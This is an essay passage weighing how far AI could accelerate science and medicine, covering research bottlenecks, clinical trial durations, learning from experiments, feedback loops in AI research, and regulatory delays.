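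Jones's model counts what tasks cost, and spending more money does not shorten a fixed wait. A company that saves money on data analysis can hire more technicians or add more hospitals to a trial, but patients still have to take the drug for a year. For such steps the last column is the better guide, with the share measured in months on the critical path instead of in tasks.

Jones's evidence for the strength of the bottlenecks comes mainly from his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in every one, with a median of about −1. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly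 as much.

Medicine has a similar history. OpenAI cites a billionfold improvement in DNA sequencing and an 800-fold improvement in combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many molecules at once. Over the same era, the average clinical trial lengthened from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. This is strong evidence that large gains in a few tasks are not enough to speed up research as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an AI that could do nearly all the tasks, since nobody has tried one.

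Jones and Amodei are closer than they first appear. Jones starts from today's laboratories, which spend about a third of their money on things other than labour. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely productive, AI has to take over slightly more than half of researchers' present tasks to make progress ten times as fast. Taking over 25% of the tasks would make it four times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast. These figures are ceilings, since they assume that microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators also improve without limit. If only half of the existing machine tasks improved and researchers kept all their present tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

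Even a small increase in productivity growth would matter in the long run. Jones calculates that raising it from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, compared with about 15 times richer at the old rate.

### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Developers often discover a product's faults only when people use it. Where mistakes can kill, developers have to start small, study the failures and expand gradually, however capable the software is.

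Self-driving cars fit this argument. Despite extensive simulation, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses on real roads. But the recent growth of its fleet shows that feedback can come much faster once a product is safe enough to deploy more widely.

The argument applies less to research in which failure does little harm. A robotic laboratory can safely make a hundred bad enzymes a week, and researchers can learn from all of them. Drug development lies in between, since most failures happen in cells and animals but the most informative ones happen in people. Experiments are also needed to supply data, because biology lacks many of the good datasets a superintelligence would need, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*.

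### Needing fewer experiments

Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a small part of the information in most evidence. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, while human physicists needed centuries of observations. If he is right about evidence, the number of experiments in past research is a poor guide to how many a better reasoner would need.

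For example, engineers with a knowledge of physics and good measurements can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, when they might otherwise need many failed attempts.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have general relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The two theories predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple, so choosing between them takes other observations, such as the orbit of Mercury or the bending of starlight. Even if better reasoning removes the long search for a hypothesis, the hypothesis may still need to be tested.

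Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, has guessed that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and from each machine it builds. He expects this to be mainly a one-off gain. If people would need to build 100 billion robots to bring the cost down to a certain level, AI would need to build only 10 billion. With production doubling every year, AI would reach that cost a little over three years sooner. He also says the ratio could become much larger if AI finds better methods of learning, as people did when they developed modern science. No experiment supports the figure of ten, so it is best read as an illustration.

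A tenfold gain from AI might cut a search from 20 six-month rounds to two, reducing ten years to one, but a single five-year trial would still take five years.

### Delays in AI research itself

Critics of Amodei's essay ask why AI should stop at roughly the level of a Nobel laureate. He replies in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but the other limits will make this matter less than people might think. How soon AI could become a much better reasoner depends on delays in AI research, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides into three loops.

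| What AI improves | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, such as training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 1 million times |
| Number of chips | Years to build new factories | 100,000 times |

The gains are rough estimates of how much each loop could increase effective computing power. If every three-month training run made AI ten times as efficient, software would reach its limit after 13 runs, or a little over three years. Some improvements to a finished model take much less than three months, and AI could shorten all of these delays.

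Davidson and colleagues think the software feedback loop is the fastest but also the most likely to stall. They estimate about a 50% chance that software alone could keep progress accelerating. The chance rises to 75% when chip technology is added, and to 90% when chip production is added too, if regulation and conflict don't interfere. The two chip loops therefore matter most if software improvements get harder to find, in which case progress would have to wait for factories.

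In February 2026 Amodei estimated that AI coding tools were making work at Anthropic 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He cited Amdahl's law, saying that the company had to remove each remaining obstacle before AI could improve itself without people.

### How many rounds, and what each can teach

Much of the dispute is about how many experiments must be done in sequence. Novo Nordisk cut its rounds of molecule design from eight to three, which suggests that better prediction can remove more than half of the rounds. Understanding a disease has been harder. Alzheimer's researchers have tested drugs against amyloid for more than two decades, with each generation building on the last, and still don't know whether removing amyloid before symptoms appear helps. Running more trials at once would have saved time only if the researchers had known which alternatives to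 test.

Parallel trials also need enough patients. About 23,000 Americans develop the kind of pulmonary fibrosis that rentosertib targets each year, based on the rate that Ren and colleagues cite. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's phase 3 would need 32,000 patients. Companies could recruit abroad or share control groups, as RECOVERY did for the drugs it tested, but AI could still easily invent treatments for a rare disease faster than patients could test them.

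A yes-or-no test can at best halve a list of equally likely answers, whoever interprets the result. Finding one faulty part among a thousand can therefore take ten tests. A better reasoner can save tests by ruling out answers beforehand or by measuring something more informative. If existing knowledge narrows the thousand parts to eight, three tests are enough.

Batteries are some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because Severson and colleagues could predict when a battery would fail from its early voltage curves. The early data already contained the information they needed. The vaccine trials support the other side, since Pfizer's trial was probably too small to include any cases of myocarditis. Even a perfect reasoner would have had to predict that risk from other knowledge of the immune system.

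### Replacing tests and changing rules

One reader argues, in a reply published by Asimov Press, that Teslo underestimates what a general AI could invent. The AI might build accurate simulations, or grow organs in a laboratory to match individual patients. If such a system could predict trial results with 99% certainty, 100 times as fast as the trials themselves, people would hardly need the trials.

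It is hard to establish that 99% of predictions are correct. By the arithmetic used for self-driving cars, it would take about 300 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong, and checking many of them would require waiting for new trials.

Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, but adds that we may not know by then whether it has. To find out sooner, researchers would need measurements that reliably predict how long people will live, and he suggests these might be the most important thing to develop.

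Getting such a measurement accepted can itself take years. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an unclear approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could probably have analysed the data much faster, but companies would still have had to share them and regulators to accept the endpoint.

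Amodei told Patel he worries about this kind of delay. He expects AI to find drugs faster than regulators can process them, and wants simpler rules for drugs whose benefits are large and clear. Governments sometimes loosen rules, as the FDA recently did for animal testing and early trials, but they also tighten them, as US regulators seem to have done for genetically modified crops.

Faster approval would also encourage companies to try more treatments. Teslo cites an estimate that each year saved in bringing a therapy to market raises investment in research by 7% to 23%. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that monitoring must continue after approval, because some surprises appear only in ordinary use. With earlier access, patients benefit sooner but also bear more of the risk, as the boys treated with Skysona did.
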